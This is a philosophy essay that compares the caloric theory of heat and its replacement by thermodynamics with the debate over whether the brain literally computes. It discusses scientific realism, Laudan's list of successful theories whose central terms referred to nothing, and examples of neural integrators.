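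Thermodynamics gives the same numbers for a different reason. When the air expands, the 0.4 units leave it as work done pushing back the surroundings. When the air is compressed, that work warms it, and no hidden store of heat is involved. In his 1911 lecture *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle*, the physicist Callendar points out that Laplace's formula follows from the definitions of the specific heats and of the air's resistance to compression, whatever heat is. But in Laplace's time the formula seemed to strongly support the caloric theory, partly because nobody who thought that heat was motion had explained the speed of sound.

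Laplace's calculation was less exact than the modern one. Nobody had directly measured the heat needed to warm air in a rigid container, so he estimated the ratio of air's specific heats from experiments by Delaroche and Bérard on air at two pressures. He got 1.5, which gave a speed of sound of 345 metres per second at 6 °C, compared with the measured 337. Laplace thought that experimental error might explain the difference. He suggested that the speed of sound was perhaps the most accurate way to find the ratio, and the measured speed implied a value of 1.4254. Direct measurements in 1819 and 1822 gave 1.354 and 1.375. The historian Whewell thought that Laplace's theorem completed the solution of the problem of sound, but he found no similar confirmation of Laplace's wider hypothesis about the repulsive force of caloric.

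Laplace later argued that the specific heat of air should fall as its pressure rises. Delaroche and Bérard had found 0.267 at a pressure of 740 millimetres of mercury and 0.245 at 1,000 millimetres, almost exactly the fall his formula predicted. Forty years later, Henri Victor Regnault's more careful experiments showed that the specific heat of air hardly changes with pressure. Both the earlier measurements and Laplace's formula were wrong, and their agreement was accidental.

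### Carnot's waterfall

In *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a given amount of heat can do, and whether some other substance would serve better than steam. In a steam engine, caloric passes from the furnace to the steam and then to the cold water of the condenser. Carnot wrote that the work is due "not to an actual consumption of caloric" but to this passage from a hot body to a cold one. He compared it with a waterfall, which can turn a mill wheel without using up any water. The power of a waterfall depends on the amount of water and the height of the drop, and the power of heat depends in the same way on the amount of caloric and the difference in temperature. Fuchs, Dumont and Corni (2024), in *Carnot and the Archetype of Waterfalls*, interpret the image as showing how temperature difference, amount of heat and power are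 related.

Carnot's ideal engine is a gas in a cylinder with a piston. Its cycle has four steps:

1. The gas touches the hot body and expands, taking in heat while its temperature stays the same.
2. With the hot body removed, the gas goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The gas touches the cold body while the piston compresses it, and it gives out heat at that temperature.
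4. With the cold body removed, further compression warms the gas to the temperature at which it started.

The gas is hotter while it expands than while the piston compresses it, so it pushes harder on the piston during expansion and does more work than the compression takes. The difference is the engine's work output.

This engine is reversible, meaning that the same amount of work it produces can drive every step backwards and carry the heat from the cold body to the hot one. To be reversible, an engine must have no friction, and heat must never pass directly between bodies at noticeably different temperatures. Such a passage wastes a drop in temperature that could have produced work, just as water falling past a mill wheel wastes a drop in height.

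Carnot then proved that no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible engine running between the same two temperatures. A reversible engine running between a hot body at 373 K, the boiling point of water, and a cold body at 273 K, the melting point of ice, does about 268 joules (J) of work for every 1,000 J of heat it takes in. (Kelvins are the same size as Celsius degrees but start from absolute zero.) If another engine got 300 J of work from the same heat, we could use 268 J of it to drive the reversible engine backwards, which would return the 1,000 J to the hot body. If heat is conserved, the cold body would also end up as it began. Together, the two engines would produce 32 J of work from nothing in every cycle. Carnot thought this "entirely contrary to ideas now accepted", and concluded that no such engine can exist.

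The argument doesn't depend on what is in the cylinder, so all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures must get the same work from the same heat, whether they use steam, air or alcohol vapour. Carnot deduced from this principle that the difference between the two specific heats is the same for equal volumes of all gases under the same conditions. Callendar reports that experiments by Pierre Louis Dulong supported this result five years later.

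### How heat stopped being conserved

The caloric theory always had trouble explaining why rubbing two surfaces together produces heat, since it held that caloric cannot be created. The usual answer was that rubbing squeezes latent caloric out of the surfaces. In 1798 Count Rumford tested this answer with a blunt tool for boring cannon. In two and a half hours, the friction brought about 12 kilograms of cold water to the boil but produced only 270 grams of metal powder. If all the heat had come from the powder, each gram would have had to bring about 45 grams of water to the boil. Rumford also showed that the powder needed as much heat to warm it by one degree as solid metal did. Critics could still say that the powder had lost some of its total store of caloric, which Rumford could not measure. A year later Humphry Davy reported melting ice by rubbing two blocks together. This was harder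 to explain away, because the theory itself held that water contains more caloric than ice.

*A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* (Mendoza, 1961) summarises the usual account of these events, in which the two experiments destroyed the basis of the caloric theory, yet half a century passed before anyone measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. Callendar explains the delay by saying that the alternative was too vague to use. Rumford and Davy said that heat was a kind of motion, but not how to measure the motion or how much of it made a given amount of heat.

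Carnot himself had doubts about caloric. In a footnote in the *Reflections*, he called the conservation of heat the basis of the whole theory, but added that the theory's main principles needed careful examination. In private notes written before his death in 1832, he rejected caloric and wrote, "When a hypothesis no longer suffices to explain phenomena, it should be abandoned." He calculated that heat and work can turn into each other at a rate of 370 kilogram-metres for each kilocalorie, the heat that warms a kilogram of water by one degree. He also planned to stir water vigorously and measure both the work and the heat. But he couldn't see why an engine needed a cold body as well as a hot one if heat was only motion. His brother published the notes in 1878, too late to influence anyone.

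In the 1840s James Joule carried out such experiments in Manchester. He first studied the heat that an electric current produces in a wire. He found the same heating when he produced the current by moving the wire past a magnet, so a defender of caloric could not say that the fluid had come out of a battery. He then turned paddle wheels in an insulated can of water and found that a given amount of work always produced the same amount of heat. According to Callendar, a kilogram weight has to fall 427 metres to warm a kilogram of water by one degree.

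William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, heard Joule speak in 1847 and was torn between the two theories. In his 1849 account of Carnot's theory, Thomson admitted that Joule seemed to have shown that friction creates heat. But he kept Carnot's assumption as "the most probable basis" for a theory of engines, because giving it up would mean rebuilding the whole theory of heat. Heat passing through a solid from a hot body to a cold one also puzzled him, because an engine could have used that heat to do work. Since no energy can vanish, Thomson asked where the missing work goes, and said that nobody could yet answer.

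Rudolf Clausius argued in 1850 that most of Carnot's theory could stay. An engine gives out less heat than it takes in, and the difference becomes work. According to the historian Crosbie Smith, Clausius was responding to Thomson's paper, and Thomson knew of this response when he published his new theory in 1851.

This correction left a gap in Carnot's proof. The imaginary rival that turns 300 J into work gives only 700 J to the cold body, while the reversible engine, running backwards, takes 732 J out of it. Together they turn 32 J of heat from the cold body into work. This creates no energy, so the old argument against getting something from nothing no longer applies. Clausius and Thomson therefore each added a principle. Thomson's rules out getting work merely by cooling the coldest body available. Without it, a ship could cross the ocean without fuel by taking heat from the sea. Callendar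 thought the addition unnecessary because he considered an engine that never needs fuel absurd enough already. But the impossibility of such an engine is also a principle drawn from experience, and the conservation of energy alone doesn't imply it.

### What comes out of the engine in the same amount

On Carnot's assumption, all of the 1,000 J that enters the engine at 373 K comes out at 273 K. In fact the share that a reversible engine turns into work is the difference between the two temperatures divided by the higher one:

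(373 − 273)/373 = 0.268.

So 268 J becomes work, and 732 J comes out as heat. The amount of heat changes, but dividing each amount by the temperature at which it passes gives the same number twice:

| | Taken in at 373 K | Given out at 273 K | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1,000 J | 732 J | 268 J, which becomes work |
| Heat divided by temperature | 2.68 J/K | 2.68 J/K | none |

Clausius named the quantity in the bottom row entropy in 1865. Callendar argued that it was "merely caloric under another name". If we take caloric to be entropy, Carnot was right that a reversible engine gives out as much caloric as it takes in. The comparison with a waterfall also becomes exact, since the work is the amount of caloric multiplied by the drop in temperature (2.68 × 100 = 268 J). Carnot had written that he didn't know whether the work was proportional to the drop. Callendar proposed a unit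 of caloric called the carnot, which does one joule of work for every degree it falls.

Carnot's calculations were fairly accurate even though he measured heat in the ordinary way, because most of them concerned very small drops in temperature. An engine working between 373 K and 372 K turns only 2.7 J of every 1,000 J of heat into work, so assuming that all the heat comes out makes little difference. From data on steam at 100 °C, Carnot calculated that a kilocalorie does 1.112 kilogram-metres of work for each degree it falls. Callendar multiplied this by 373 and got 415, close to the correct value of 427 for the work equivalent of a kilocalorie. Fowler adds that real steam engines turned so little heat into work that people understandably thought none was missing.

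Callendar's identification works for reversible engines but not for calorimeters. If the 1,000 J passes from the hot body to the cold one through a metal bar instead of an engine, all 1,000 J arrives, but the entropy grows from 1,000/373, or 2.68 J/K, to 1,000/273, or 3.66 J/K. Black and Fourier were therefore relying on the conservation of energy, and Carnot, in his account of the engine, on the conservation of entropy. No single quantity behaves in both of the ways the caloric theory required, though all three thought they were dealing with one conserved quantity, and Carnot even says that he uses "heat" and "caloric" for the same thing.

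The metal bar example also resolves Thomson's puzzle. Multiplying the entropy increase of 0.98 J/K by 273 K gives 268 J, the work that a reversible engine would have done. That energy is now heat in the cold body, and it can't do the work unless there is something even colder.

Callendar accepted that caloric in his sense can increase, and replaced the old law with the rule that nothing can destroy it. He thought the theory's only defect was that Carnot had not distinguished caloric from what a calorimeter measures. He also tried to show that Carnot had never claimed that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in, only that the two amounts were "compensated". That reading is too generous, because elsewhere in the *Reflections* Carnot writes an equation that sets the two equal.

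A theory can seem to have changed more than it did because a term was replaced, or less because the term was kept. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, makes this point by imagining that physicists had kept the word "caloric" and used it for entropy. Textbooks might then say that caloric exists and that Carnot was mistaken only in thinking that it never increases. But entropy isn't made of particles that repel one another. Callendar knew this, and recommended the fluid picture only as a convenient way of thinking.

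### What stayed and what went

| Part of the caloric theory | What became of it | In thermodynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Heat lost equals heat gained in a calorimeter | Kept unchanged | Holds when no appreciable work is done |
| Fourier's equations for heat flow in solids | Kept unchanged | Still in use |
| Laplace's correction to the speed of sound | Kept unchanged | Work of compression warms the air |
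| No engine does better than a reversible one | Kept unchanged | The proof needs a new principle |
| Latent heat | Kept with a new meaning | Energy that melts or boils a substance without warming it |
| A reversible engine gives out all the caloric it takes in | Kept with a new meaning | True of entropy, false of heat |
| The waterfall | Kept with a new meaning | Work equals entropy times the drop in temperature |
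| The total amount of heat never changes | Dropped | Heat and work can turn into each other |
| Friction squeezes out latent caloric | Dropped | Friction turns work into heat |
| Heat is a weightless fluid whose particles repel one another | Dropped | Nothing corresponds to it |

Carnot's engine needed little change to fit the new theory. In Thomson's version of the third step, the piston compresses the gas until the gas has given out as much heat as it took in. His brother James instead stopped the compression at the point from which the fourth step would return the gas to its starting temperature. Thomson later said that the assumption that heat is a substance had affected no other part of his description of the cycle. Philosophers still disagree about how much the caloric theory's successes owed to the parts that physicists dropped. *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*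 (Cañas, 2025) reviews this dispute.

Clausius and Thomson believed that heat was a motion of tiny particles, but classical thermodynamics needs neither this belief nor caloric. It treats heat as energy that passes between bodies because they differ in temperature, and calculates changes in entropy from amounts of heat and temperatures. The limit of 268 J would be the same if matter were continuous. Fowler mentions that Wilhelm Ostwald and Ernst Mach were still arguing against atoms almost a century after physicists first tried to picture caloric among atoms. They wanted science to look for laws relating measurable quantities, such as pressure, volume and temperature, and classical thermodynamics consists of such laws. Atoms matter for other questions, such as why the ratio of the specific heats is about 1.4 for air but 1.67 for helium. Classical thermodynamics has to take both numbers from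 experiment.

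## Whether the models' success shows that the brain computes

Laplace and Carnot got correct results from a theory about a fluid that does not exist. Many defenders of the literal claim nevertheless argue from the success of computational models that the brain computes. Their argument has four steps:

1. Computational models explain and predict a great deal about how people and other animals perceive, learn, remember and move.
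2. Scientists who build these models attribute the computations to the brain itself, whereas meteorologists do not attribute theirs to the atmosphere.
3. The best explanation of the models' success is that the brain performs those computations.
4. So the brain probably computes.

This is an inference to the best explanation, like inferring from droppings and gnawed cheese that there are mice in the kitchen. The conclusion can be false even if the first two steps are true, because something else may explain the success better. Colombo and Piccinini defend the argument in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023). They count a model as successful if it fits a wide range of data, covers many phenomena, makes new predictions that experiments can test, and lets us work out what would have happened under different conditions. They say that anyone who denies that the brain literally computes still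 has to explain why such models work.

### Learning from surprises

Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which an animal or a machine uses rewards and punishments to choose its future actions. A honeybee, for instance, has to learn how much nectar to expect from flowers of each colour. A simple version of the rule is

new expectation = old expectation + α × (nectar received − old expectation),

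where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the bee learns. The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose that α is 1/4 and that the bee expects 2 units of nectar from a blue flower. If the next blue flower has 6, the error is 4 and the bee now expects 3. If the one after that also has 6, the error is 3 and the expectation rises to 3.75.

The activity of some dopamine neurons fits this rule. They fire in bursts when a reward is larger than the animal expected, pause when it is smaller, and fire at their usual rate when it is as expected. Scientists have used models of this kind for mice, monkeys and people, and engineers have used the same methods to build programs that play Go. Some psychiatrists estimate patients' learning rates from their choices, hoping to improve diagnosis and treatment.

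Colombo and Piccinini concede that the general claim that brains compute "does not offer a strong guide to research". Specific hypotheses do guide research, and in their view the success of these hypotheses shows that computing is at least one important thing the nervous system does. But a hypothesis like the bee's rule supports the claim that brains literally compute only if following the rule counts as computing. A cooling cup of coffee follows a rule of the same form, since the difference between its temperature and the room's shrinks by roughly the same fraction every minute. If the fraction is 1/10, coffee at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C cools to 74 °C in the first minute. People don't conclude from this that the coffee is computing or learning the room's temperature.

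Piccinini can answer that the bee's brain has the function of keeping track of nectar, while the coffee has no such function. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is that bees need nectar and that natural selection favours bees that find it. The rule would fit the data just as well if the brain lacked that function.

### From diagrams to simulated neurons

In *Objections to Computationalism*, Miłkowski rejects the idea that computational models are metaphors, because experiments can refute a model but not a metaphor. He adds that if these models are merely subjective, then so are the mathematical models of physics. This is a good reason to think that a computational model can be true of the brain, but not yet that the brain computes, since a model of a planet's orbit can also be tested and true.

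Miłkowski also argues from improvements in models of memory. In the 1960s the zoologist J. Z. Young described the octopus brain as a computer that controls behaviour. He distinguished a memory system for sight from one for touch, and later proposed that memory consists of units that record one bit each. But Young offered box-and-arrow diagrams instead of simulations, and his comparisons with computers produced no precise predictions.

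In 2012 Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published Spaun, a large simulation of the brain built from model neurons that fire in pulses, as real ones do. It includes a model of working memory, which holds a few items for a short time. When people repeat a list in order, they remember the first and last items best, and Spaun shows the same pattern. In a test with lists of digits, 17 of 22 average human scores fell within the range the researchers calculated from 40 runs of the model. The model also yields a testable prediction about how firing patterns in part of the frontal cortex should change during such a task. Miłkowski thinks this progress from loose comparison to testable detail vindicates computationalism as a research tradition.

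The equations that specify Spaun's memory produce the advantage for first and last items only when simulated neurons carry out the calculation, because individual neurons reach a limit on how strongly they can respond. Miłkowski takes this to show that good models must include the neurons, and he seems right. But then the model's success is partly due to a physical limit on cells rather than to the computation the equations describe, which makes it less straightforward evidence that the brain computes.

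Miłkowski takes the idea of a research tradition from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who judged traditions partly by how well they solve problems. The caloric theory also made progress by that standard, from Black's work on melting ice to Carnot's on engines.

### Computing without digits

In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, Maley (2022) starts from a test for computing rather than from the success of models. Maley points out that the mathematical theory of what computers can do doesn't determine which physical things are computers, just as number theory doesn't determine how to divide a cloudy sky into separate clouds. On Maley's test, something computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates physical representations and that responds to and changes only the properties that do the representing.

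A digital computer can represent 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog computer can represent it with 86 volts in a single part of the circuit. A mechanism that changes these voltages in the right way is computing, but someone who warms the circuit with a hair dryer is not.

Maley applies the test to moths that can hear the bats that hunt them. As a bat's call gets louder, nerve cells from the moth's ear fire faster. At low rates the moth steers away from the sound, and at high rates it flies erratically or closes its wings. Maley takes the firing rate to represent how close the bat is. Since the circuit that controls the wings responds to that rate, the moth's nervous system literally computes, probably in the analog way. Maley stresses that the claim could turn out to be false, either because brains contain no representations or because their mechanisms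 also respond to other properties.

Maley's argument answers critics like Brette who object that brains don't run programs, since a slide rule computes without running one. It is less convincing about representation. Maley relies partly on nearly all cognitive scientists accepting that brains have representations, but most physicists around 1800 accepted caloric, a fluid that turned out not to exist. A radical critic like Chemero could say that the firing rate merely links the bat to the wings, as the swinging arms on a steam engine link its speed to its valve. The other condition, that the mechanisms respond only to firing rates, is easier to test and might fail. If neurons' signals also depend on chemicals that drift through cell membranes, as Seth describes, it isn't clear that the brain meets this condition.

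In an earlier paper, Maley suggested keeping the view that the brain is a computer by broadening "computation" to include the analog kind. Analog computers have a long history, so this is not a trick to save the theory, but it does change it. McCulloch and Pitts thought of neurons as logical switches, and a brain that computes only in the way a slide rule does is very different from that.

### How the brain keeps track of where the eyes point

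Colombo and Piccinini ask why scientists' models succeed, whereas Shagrir asks why the brain's own mechanisms do. One of the clearest examples of such a mechanism is the integrator that holds the eyes still. The brain's main commands for eye movements resemble velocity signals, but holding the eyes in a new position takes a steady signal that depends on position. David Robinson, who first suggested the integrator, reasoned that the brain must derive this position signal from the velocity-like commands.

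Velocity and position are mathematically related in anything that moves. If an eye starts at position x(0) and its velocity at each moment s is v(s), its position at time t is

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds.

The integral adds up velocity multiplied by time over the whole movement. For example, an eye that turns at 200 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds moves 10 degrees.

Now suppose, with invented figures, that a velocity neuron changes its firing by 2 spikes per second for each degree per second, and a position neuron changes its firing by 4 spikes per second for each degree. If the eye turns right and then partly back, the changes are:

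| Movement | Eye's velocity | Change in eye's position | Change in velocity neuron's firing during the movement | Lasting change in position neuron's firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for 0.05 seconds | 200°/s | 10° | 400 spikes/s | 40 spikes/s |
| Left for 0.04 seconds | −100°/s | −4° | −200 spikes/s | −16 spikes/s |
| Both together | | 6° | | 24 spikes/s |

The last column is always twice the velocity neuron's change in firing multiplied by the time. Apart from the factor of two, the two firing rates are related in the same way as the eye's velocity and position. Shagrir generalises this idea in *Brains as analog-model computers* (2010). On this view, a system computes when the relation between its own states simulates a mathematical relation between the things those states represent. "Analog" here means that one system models another, and the signals don't have to vary continuously.

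The match explains why the mechanism works. If the position neurons were related to the velocity neurons in some other way, the eyes would not stay where the movement had left them. Halassa points out in *Is the Brain a Computer?* that a single neuron could not hold the total, because it gradually loses the charge it has accumulated. If the stored total halved every tenth of a second, a signal for 10 degrees would fall to 1.25 degrees after three-tenths of a second, and the eyes would drift back towards the centre. The brain therefore needs a network whose cells excite or inhibit one another so that the total persists.

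Experiments on goldfish support the model. *Eye position and eye velocity integrators reside in separate brainstem nuclei* reports recordings from two neighbouring groups of cells. One turns velocity commands into position signals, and the other stores how fast the head and the surroundings are moving relative to each other. Numbing each group with lidocaine disrupted the fish's eye movements in the ways the researchers expected. Beyond eye movements, integrators are among the most important models of short-term memory, according to Fee's *Neural Integrators*.

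This is a better argument than one from predictive success alone, because it identifies a relation that could have been absent and explains what goes wrong without it. But in 2006 Shagrir held that anything can be seen as a computer, and that being one is "a matter of perspective". He does not conclude that the brain has a special property that stomachs and washing machines lack. We see the brain as a computer when we want to explain how it performs a task described in terms of what its states represent. Researchers do, however, discover the match between the inner and outer relations.

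Suppose someone adjusts the flow of water into a tank to match the speed of a car. The water level will show how far the car has gone, so we can say that the tank computes the distance. If the water flows in exactly the same way but has nothing to do with a car, the tank no longer matches any outside relation. So on Shagrir's view, we have to know what a system's states represent before we can say what it computes. For the eyes, Egan could explain the same success without representation, by saying that the muscles need a signal proportional to the total movement and the network supplies it.

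### Laudan's list

Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The argument from success applies the same reasoning to the brain. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Laudan argues that the history of science doesn't support this reasoning. He accepts that science is successful, and he counts a theory as successful if it has worked in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and covered a broad range of facts. Colombo and Piccinini use a similar standard.

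Laudan then lists a dozen theories that he considers successful although their central terms referred to nothing. The list includes caloric, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off), the vital forces of physiology and the aether that supposedly carried light. He suspects that for every successful theory about things that exist, one could find half a dozen like these. Theories about real things can also fail. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, several people proposed that heat was motion, but Laudan counts their theories as unsuccessful.

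*In defense of convergent realism* (Hardin and Rosenberg, 1982) defends one of several realist replies, that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. This may help realists about heat, but it does little for the literal claim that the brain computes. If nothing in the brain were a computation, that claim would be false even if the rest of the theory were nearly right.

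Other realists say that only success in a mature science is a sign of truth. Laudan objects that they tend to define a mature science as one in which each theory preserves its predecessor's results, which makes their thesis true by definition. He adds that this reply leaves the successes of immature sciences unexplained. Defenders of the literal claim would also have trouble using it, because cognitive scientists still disagree about what kind of computation the brain performs. Many people would therefore say that their science is not mature, and then its successes would not support the argument.

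Laudan's list can't be used to estimate how often successful theories turn out to be false, because he chose the examples to make a point and some were much more successful than others. The ancient theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids had no success comparable to Laplace's correction to the speed of sound, which he derived using the caloric theory of heat. That success makes caloric one of the hardest cases for realists to dismiss.

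### Did the fluid do any work?

Realists often divide an old theory into working posits, which scientists need to derive its successful predictions, and idle posits, which they don't. If success supports only the working posits, a realist can give up the idle ones without giving up realism. Psillos (1994) argues in *A Philosophical Study of the Transition from the Caloric Theory of Heat to Thermodynamics* that caloric, the supposed material fluid of heat, was an idle posit. The laws of calorimetry, the law for gases that expand or contract without exchanging heat, and Carnot's theory of engines did not depend on the assumption that heat is a substance. They were also approximately true, and physicists can derive them from thermodynamics.

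Logically, Psillos has a strong case. Calculating the final temperature of hot copper in cold water requires only that the water gain the heat the copper loses, and Laplace's formula for the speed of sound holds whatever heat is. Carnot's proof is a harder case for him. It didn't require a fluid, but it did require that an engine give out as much heat as it takes in, which is false. That assumption was a working posit, and physicists had to add a new principle to repair the proof. So dividing a theory into parts lets the realist answer the objection that the fluid doesn't exist, but it doesn't guarantee that working posits are true.

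Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, rejects Psillos's account of the history. Chang argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, and that the parts later physicists kept were not the ones the caloric theorists thought best supported. This makes Psillos's strategy hard to apply to a current theory. If the best physicists of 1820 could not tell which parts of their theory would last, today's cognitive scientists may not be able to either.

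Psillos and Chang seem to be asking different questions. Psillos asks whether someone could derive the result without the fluid, and Chang asks what the people who derived it were relying on. Both can be right, because Laplace reasoned about latent caloric even though his formula doesn't need it. Part of the dispute is about how firmly Black and Lavoisier believed that heat was matter. Cañas argues that historians can settle this by judging which reconstruction of their statements is better.

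Chang adds that the survival of part of a theory does not show that the part is true. Later scientists may keep an assumption because nobody has yet had a reason to test it. The conservation of heat survived for decades in this way.

### Keeping the structure and replacing the fluid

Structural realists accept that science often gets the nature of unobservable things wrong, but hold that it can still get the relations between them right. John Worrall revived this view in 1989 with an example from optics. As *Beyond Structural Realism* explains, he identified structure with mathematical content and pointed out that some of that content survived when physicists replaced Augustin Fresnel's theory of light in an ether with James Clerk Maxwell's theory of fields.

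Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, look for the same pattern in theories of heat. On the caloric theory, heating a body adds caloric, which increases the repulsion inside the body and makes it expand. On the kinetic theory, heating a body adds energy of motion, which increases the pressure inside and makes it expand. The relations stay the same when energy replaces caloric and pressure replaces repulsion. Votsis and Schurz conclude that the caloric theory succeeded here because it had the structure right.

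They also consider latent heat, which both theories recognise. Black merely supposed that caloric combines with water particles in a way that a thermometer can't detect. Physicists now know that the energy loosens the bonds between molecules, and they have independent evidence that these bonds exist.

The structure in the first example is little more than the claim that increasing one quantity increases a second, which increases a third. Almost any theory that explains expansion by something pushing outwards would share this structure, so its survival is weak evidence that the caloric theorists had discovered anything about the unobservable world. Laplace's formula is a better example because it specifies exactly how much faster sound travels than Newton calculated.

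The eye-movement model also has a specific structure, in which the firing of one group of cells is the running total of the firing of another. A structural realist could accept this and take no position on what else the cells do. On Chalmers's account of implementation, that would be enough for the cells to compute, provided that the causal relations hold reliably, but Piccinini and Shagrir would require more. Structural realism therefore supports the literal claim that the brain computes only for people who think that having the right structure is enough for computing.

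### How much the success counts for

The strength of the argument depends on how likely the models would be to succeed if the brain did not compute. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the brain computes in the demanding sense that Piccinini or Shagrir has in mind, and thinks that if it does, the models had a 90% chance of succeeding as well as they have. If the chance of the same success is only 10% when the brain does not compute, the evidence should raise their confidence to 90%. If that chance is 60%, their confidence should rise only to 60%.

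Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the chance that the models would succeed even if the brain didn't compute can't be tiny. Computational models work well for the weather, and a network can predict how neurons fire without working the way they do. A success like the eye-movement integrator is harder to explain away, because researchers proposed a particular relation, recorded from cells that showed it and disrupted it with an anaesthetic. That success would be surprising if the relation didn't hold, but not necessarily if the brain didn't compute in a demanding sense.

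Defenders of the literal claim can avoid this difficulty by adopting a weaker definition of computing. If computing only requires the right causal relations, as Chalmers holds, then evidence for the eye-movement model is evidence that part of the brain computes, and no further inference is needed. But then other things with the same relations also compute, perhaps including the cup of coffee.

Caloric shows that a theory can make precise predictions even if what it posits does not exist, but it does not show that the brain doesn't compute. Physicists gave up caloric because Joule's experiments contradicted the conservation of heat, and because thermodynamics accounted for the theory's successes without it. In the study of the mind, no general rival to computation has similarly accounted for the models' successes. Critics have offered good alternatives to particular models, such as the account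 of how fielders catch a ball, but each is evidence against computation only in the capacity it explains.

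## What in cognitive science would correspond to caloric

Physicists dropped caloric but kept Laplace's formula for the speed of sound. If cognitive science is heading for a similar change, it would drop some parts of its present theories and keep others, but people who draw historical comparisons disagree about which parts those are.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard, in *Mind as Process*, describes a pattern in which scientists replace substances with processes: phlogiston with combustion, caloric with random thermal motion, and the vital fluid with the self-reproducing organisation of living things. He thinks studies of the mind are the main exception. But the "substance" he wants to replace is content, not computation. In his view, psychologists treat content as the ancient Greeks treated earth, air, fire and water, as something that can be combined and passed on but never created.

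In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) also mention caloric as a standard example of something scientists stopped believing in. They ask whether beliefs could turn out not to exist either. Horst, in *Symbols, Computation & Intentionality*, instead compares computer science to the calculus, which made Newton's mechanics possible. Kirchhoff compares computation in the brain to an ideal gas. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Brain Abstracted*, devotes a chapter to the theory that behaviour is built from reflexes.

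None of these authors argues that computational models could survive even if the computational theory of mind were rejected, as the mathematics of caloric survived after caloric was rejected. The three versions below are reconstructions based on views that people do hold.

| What corresponds to caloric | What would survive | Who comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Computation itself | The mathematics that relates inputs to outputs | Kirchhoff |
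| Symbols with content | Computation | Ramsey and colleagues, on beliefs |
| Computation, under its old description | Computation, reinterpreted as causal organisation | Chalmers |

### Dropping computation and keeping the mathematics

Kirchhoff, in *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff’s The Idealized Mind*, writes that "the brain does not literally compute", although it might be useful to model it as if it did. To see what the models would lose if he is right, we can return to the row of eight light intensities, in which the first four are 10 and the last four are 50. Suppose the light at the fifth place drops to 10, which moves the edge one place to the right. According to Marr and Hildreth's model, the off-centre cell at place 3 should stop firing, the on-centre cell at place 7 should start firing, and at place 5 an off-centre cell should fire instead of an on-centre one.

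Anyone can work this out from the filter's weights and the assumption that the cells' firing follows the weighted sum. The calculation doesn't require that the cells have the function of computing, as Piccinini's account does, or that their firing represents anything, as Shagrir's does. It doesn't need the claim that the cells compute in either of these demanding senses, just as calculating the final temperature of hot copper in cold water doesn't need caloric.

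But keeping only the mathematics of inputs and outputs would discard too much. Marr and Hildreth also proposed that cells in the cortex work like logic gates, and recordings cast doubt on this. Those recordings are relevant only if the model describes what happens between the image and the list of edges. When physicists gave up caloric, they kept the four steps of Carnot's engine as well as the ratio of work to heat. A sensible proposal to drop the claim that the mind is a computation would likewise keep the model's inner steps, as claims about what causes what.

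The comparison with ideal gases also supports less than Kirchhoff wants. The molecules of an ideal gas take up no room and don't attract one another. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide in 22.4 litres at 0 °C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.014 bar, and a standard correction for the size and attraction of the molecules gives 1.009 bar. Ideal gases don't exist, but real gases behave in nearly the same way. No such correction could turn caloric into something that exists. If computation is like an ideal gas, we should expect the brain to do something close to computing.

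In his reply to Drayson, Kirchhoff says that most models combine idealised parts, which don't represent anything, with other parts. This distinction differs from the one between idle and working posits, because a model's predictions can depend on an idealised part. For example, the prediction about places 3, 5 and 7 depends on the edge filter simply adding up its weighted inputs, which many real ganglion cells don't quite do. Drayson, in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, asks how a model could help anyone reason about the causes in a system without representing them in some way.

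Maley, in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, worries that Kirchhoff's reasoning would apply to every measurement. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations treat the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane as changing smoothly, although separate ions carry the current. If the equations give 45 millivolts at a certain moment, we still expect the cell to be at about 45 millivolts, and neuroscientists can check. Maley agrees with Kirchhoff that a successful computational model need not describe a computation. Engineers model how heat spreads through a computer, but that process is not one of the computer's computations. Nearly everyone agrees that the same machine also computes, so a model of a process doesn't show whether that process is a computation.

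### Dropping content and keeping computation

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if certain neural-network models of memory are right, there are no beliefs as common sense understands them. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each of which is about something and can cause other beliefs and actions. Someone might, for example, forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator but forget nothing else. Some older models of memory allow for this by giving each fact its own node in a network of labelled links, so that deleting one node leaves the rest unchanged. In the networks Ramsey and colleagues discuss, many facts share the same connections, and no separate part stores the fact about the keys. These networks are still computational models, so cognitive science could reject beliefs on these grounds and still keep computation.

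In Marr and Hildreth's model, content is an idle posit for most of the derivation. The symbols with content are the entries in the final list, such as the one for an edge at position (104, 23). We don't need them to predict which cells will fire when the light changes, or to explain why the filter is useful, which relies on the spatial coincidence assumption about surfaces and light. We refer to content when we say that the system made a mistake, such as taking a shadow for the edge of a table.

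Content is harder to do without in explaining how people reason. Suppose some people think mountain snow delays their train, and then find out that it has snowed there. They will usually expect the train to be late. Ramsey and colleagues use this example to show that common-sense psychology relies on what beliefs are about. These people may speak different languages, and some may have seen the snow while others heard about it on the radio. It is hard to say what they have in common without mentioning what they believe. Content is a working posit here, at least until someone finds another way to state the regularity.

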